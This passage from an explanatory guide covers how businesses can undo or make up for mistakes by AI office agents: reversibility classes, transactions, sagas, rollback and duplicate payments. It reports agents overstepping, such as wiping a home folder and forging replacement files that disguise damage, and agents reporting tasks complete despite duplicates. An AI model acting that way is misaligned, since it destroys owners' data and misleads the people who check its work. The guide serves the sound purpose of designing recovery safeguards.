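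5. Establish what changed. The owner compares the lists of hashes, then looks at the storage service's activity log, the history of changes in the accounts, and the Sent folder.
6. Restore to a separate place, preferably on another disk, and leave the damaged folder as it is. If the backup turns out to be incomplete, the owner can then still go back to the damaged version for whatever it contains.
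7. Reconcile later edits. Colleagues may have worked on the files since the agent started, so the owner copies their changes into the restored versions before putting those back into use.

### Why the agent should not repair its own mistake

When an agent tries to undo its own mistake, it can add damage that is harder to see than the original mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to catalogue some image files, including six deliberately faulty ones that it was supposed to leave unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program replaced the six with valid images. The agent later made new faulty files to replace them. Other software rejected the new files, as it was meant to, so they seemed right, but their contents didn't match the originals.

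An office agent that overwrote a supplier's invoice could similarly produce a new document with the right name and plausible amounts. The owner would then have a forged invoice and no sign that the real one was missing.

Agents also tend to work around a mistake instead of removing it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Something had flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the faulty information or change. The study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents correct themselves.

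Similarly, the agent that wiped the developer's home folder was trying to undo an earlier error. An agent can still help once the owner has restored the files elsewhere. In a new session with read-only access, it could list the differences between the restored folder and the damaged one, and the owner could decide what to do about each.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), published in November, sorts agents' actions by what it would take to undo them. The examples here apply its classes to the firm.

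| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Read an order |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | Move a private file, with a log |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Enter a bill that the firm can void |
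| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access to the books |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for it | Never act alone | Email a supplier |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent who would restore it already has the right to do so, without anyone else's help.
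- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

An audit log may meet the first condition without the other two. For example, the log might show that Harlow's bank details changed on Tuesday and what they were before. But if the firm paid the new account on Wednesday, changing the details back doesn't return the money.

An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. An overwritten price list is restorable if the firm has version history and irreversible if it has no copy. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let a product treat an edit as R1 only after the product confirms that it has saved the earlier state. If the save fails, the product uses the stricter class.

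They also built a guard that leaves R0 and R1 actions to the product's ordinary settings and asks the user about the rest. It didn't reduce the number of permission prompts, even though the agent could make restorable changes without asking. Over 1,209 recorded runs with no attack, the guard would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Letting the guard save files beforehand removed only one prompt. Few of the recorded actions were eligible for this step, so the guard might do better in a product that works mainly on private files.

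The guard would have stopped all 29 recorded attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from treating web browsing as a possible way for data to leak out.

The tool labels are drafts. The researchers classified 536 tools with AI assistance, and one researcher then reviewed a sample. The reviewer rated 148 tools, in 139 cases by approving ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Even so, only 75 of the ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether an automatic notification to an outsider makes an action irreversible. A designer could reasonably adopt the five classes and three conditions, but should check the labels for individual tools before using them.

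### How a restore can erase a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file between the agent's mistake and the restore. They used four small text files and three ways of restoring them.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
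| In a different paragraph | Later edit erased | Nothing restored; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | Nothing restored; later edit kept | Nothing restored; later edit kept |

A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file while keeping changes made later. It compares the version from before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current one, and can then remove what the agent changed and keep the rest. When the agent's edit and a later one affect the same line, a person has to decide which part to keep because the software can't determine this.

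Databases have the same problem. In another test, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but the added row was lost. An owner who checked only that the restored accounts matched the backup would think the restore had worked.

An "undo the last change" command can be even worse, because it may undo the wrong person's work. The researchers tested this in Git with a colleague saving a change after the agent had saved its own. The command removed the colleague's change from the project's current version and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

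These were constructed tests, so they show that such losses can happen, but not how often. They also left out edits people make during the restore. An owner can avoid most of that risk by asking colleagues to stop work for an hour.

Unsaved work may have no earlier version to restore. In further tests, the researchers closed browser tabs containing half-written text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and formatted text was lost in all three. Many websites save drafts automatically, but on one that doesn't, an agent that closes the wrong tab could lose a colleague's unfinished message.

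### Transactions and compensating actions

Software can make undoing changes a routine part of an agent's work by grouping the changes into transactions, each of which is either kept or cancelled as a whole. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses transactions for agents that repair faults in large online services, where a bad repair could make the fault worse.

1. Before the agent changes anything, STRATUS records the current state.
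2. The agent runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS refuses commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it turns a deletion into a move to a backup disk.
3. Software then scores the health of the service by counting alarms, broken service promises and failed machines.
4. If the score is no worse than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. If it is worse, STRATUS undoes them all, starting with the most recent.

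A repair may make things worse for a while. In one of the researchers' examples, the severity score rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the score rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which brings the score back to 15.

Undoing the most recent change first matters for ordinary files too. Suppose the agent renames "prices" to "prices old", then renames "prices draft" to "prices". If someone undoes the first rename before the second, changing "prices old" back to "prices" may overwrite the draft, which now has that name. Undoing the second rename first avoids this because it frees the name.

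Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated faults.

| Version | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts, each starting from the result of the last | 3 of 13 |
| Repeated attempts, undoing each failure first | 9 of 13 |

The test was small and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Still, it suggests that most of the benefit of retrying came from starting with a clean state. This is another reason to restore the files before letting an agent try again.

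STRATUS relies on two conditions that an office rarely meets. The first is that only one agent may make changes at a time, so nobody else's work gets mixed up with the changes it may have to undo. The second is a measure of system health that shows when something has gone wrong, but an accounting service gives no warning when a bill is recorded under the wrong supplier.

Some actions have no exact reverse, and for these software engineers use sagas. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already done. The firm's version might look like this:

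| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Enter the bill | Void the bill |
| Schedule the payment | Cancel the payment |
| Tell the supplier that payment is on its way | Send a correction |

The order for undoing steps depends on which steps rely on others. The firm should cancel the payment before it voids the bill, because the payment refers to the bill. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that records these dependencies and uses them to work out the order.

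A compensating action can go wrong like any other action. If the agent voids the wrong bill while cleaning up, the firm has two mistakes to fix. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore requires separate authorisation for any compensating action. The owner should likewise approve each proposed refund or correction email individually.

A product could go further and refuse any action it cannot reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated customer-service agents, blocking each change unless the software could find a sequence of steps to reverse or adequately offset it. Average task scores improved in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains came from weaker models handling airline bookings, while scores often fell in retail and with stronger models. The scores measure only completed tasks, so the rule may have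 prevented some harm that they don't show. For the firm, such a rule would block every email to a supplier, and the owner would soon find the product useless.

### Returning an agent to an earlier point

Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind, a system that lets the agent itself return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves the workspace files and the text the model is working from. When the agent chooses one of these saved points, the system restores the files and text, adds a note with lessons from the failed attempt, and lets the agent continue.

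Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. The agent completed 62.2% of them when it could only keep going and 87.8% when it could rewind. The researchers also had an agent continue each of 50 failed attempts both ways. It rescued 30% with rewinding and 8% without.

Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered.

| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
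|---|---|
| Files and text, with the note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Files and text, without the note | 51.2% |
| Text only, with the note | 43.9% |

Restoring only the agent's text record, and not the files, gave a worse result than never rewinding. The agent then works from a record that describes the files as they used to be, while the files still contain the failed attempt. Someone who goes back to an earlier message in a chat may create the same mismatch unless the product also restores the files.

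These gains depended on the agent knowing that it had failed. After each submission, the test software reported which requirement the agent had not yet met. Nobody would tell the firm's agent that it had typed 1,540 instead of 1,450, so it would have no reason to rewind.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, such as a sent email or an accounting entry. This kind of recovery, called rollback, is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls it the rarest capability.

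### Payments and messages that happen twice

An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of paying. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores it to the moment before the transfer, so it makes the transfer again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Banks and other services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the service carries out the request only once. An ordinary program sends the same reference when it tries again, but a restored agent writes its request afresh and may create a new reference. If it does, the bank treats the two requests as separate transfers.

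Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. They also found reports of repeated actions or related faults, including duplicate emails and charges, in 12 frameworks and products for building or running agents. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the part that gets restored, so that software can recognise a repeat, but they haven't tested this.

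A restore can also make a used approval usable again. In the same study, an agent received a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and used it. After a restore, the agent still held the approval and had no memory of using it, so an employee could get the agent to use it on a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

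Duplicates can happen without a restore, because an agent may not know whether its request succeeded. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. The service may have entered the bill even though the confirmation never reached the agent.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action in such cases, using simulated billing, email and other services. The six strongest models were told to do everything exactly once.

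| What went wrong | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents usually checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. Checking didn't help when the first request was still in progress, because there was nothing to find yet. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error, so it had no reason to check. Suppose three of the firm's 320 bills and emails run into problems. If 0.5% of such cases led to a duplicate, about one job in 67 would have one. At 56%, the firm could expect one or two duplicates per job.

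Waiting longer before checking helps only if the delay is short. Li also simulated delays between 40 seconds and two hours, and agents that waited an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of episodes. Letting every service accept an idempotency key worked better, cutting duplicates from 28% to 4% over a wider range of faults. However, the firm can't add keys to a service that doesn't offer them.

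Some software automatically repeats every failed request, which can create duplicates. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), simple automatic retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in 53% of trials with two small models and 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same Gemini model created duplicates in about 14% of Li's episodes with a lost reply, a misleading error or a half-finished batch. The studies used different tasks, but the retries probably explain much of the gap, because Li's agents could check what had happened before trying again. When Li added automatic retries, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

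The agent's final report probably won't reveal a duplicate, since Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the episodes that had one. The owner can reduce the risk by telling the agent to stop and report any failed payment, bill or email instead of sending it again. When Li's agents had no way to look up what had happened, they usually asked a person, and they caused fewer duplicates than when they could look it up.

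After an interruption, the owner should start a new session instead of restoring the old one. The owner can check the accounts and the Sent folder to see which bills have been paid and which emails have been sent, then give the agent a list of the rest.

### Four mistakes in the firm's job

Suppose the agent has made four mistakes by the time the owner checks its work on Friday afternoon.

| Mistake | What the firm can restore | What it can offset | What it can only tell people about |
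|---|---|---|---|
| Filed Harlow's contract in the wrong folder | The contract's location | Nothing to offset | The contents, if an outsider opened them there |
| Overwrote the price list | The old prices | Quotes sent with wrong prices | Customers' knowledge of those prices |
| Entered Harlow's £1,450 bill twice | The correct balance, if nobody has paid | A second payment, through a refund or credit | A wrong figure that someone has already relied on |
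| Sent Harlow's discrepancy email to Benton, another supplier | Nothing | Benton's confusion, with a correction | Harlow's prices and order details |

The log of moves shows where the contract used to be. Before moving it back, the owner checks whether a colleague has saved another copy there under the same name, since the move could overwrite that copy. The owner also checks who could open the folder it was moved to by mistake. A file in shared storage often takes on its folder's sharing settings, so a contract in a folder that Benton uses may have been visible to Benton.

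The agent overwrote the price list on Wednesday, and a colleague added two new prices on Thursday. The owner restores Tuesday's version under a different name, compares it with the current one, and copies in the two new prices. The owner then replaces the damaged list with the restored one, but keeps the damaged copy for a while in case the comparison missed something. Customers who received quotes based on the wrong prices need corrected ones, and the firm may decide to honour any quote a customer has already accepted.

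Before removing the duplicate bill, the owner confirms that Harlow sent only one invoice, because two genuine invoices can have the same amount. If nobody has paid, the owner voids the duplicate, adds a note explaining why, and checks Harlow's total again. Restoring Tuesday's accounts from a backup would also remove the duplicate, but it would erase everything colleagues have entered since. If the firm has paid twice, it can ask Harlow for a refund or a credit against the next order. The firm will still have been without £1,450 in the meantime, which is why Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

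A restore point can't undo the email to Benton. Deleting it from the Sent folder removes only the firm's copy, which the firm may need later. The owner should write to Benton personally, explain that the message was meant for someone else, and ask Benton to delete it. Benton may agree but has already seen what Harlow charges. If the email revealed terms that the firm and Harlow had agreed to keep private, the owner should tell Harlow. If it contained personal information, data protection law may also require the firm to report the disclosure, sometimes within days. The owner should then check the Sent folder and, if the agent hasn't already sent Harlow the email it should have received, send it.
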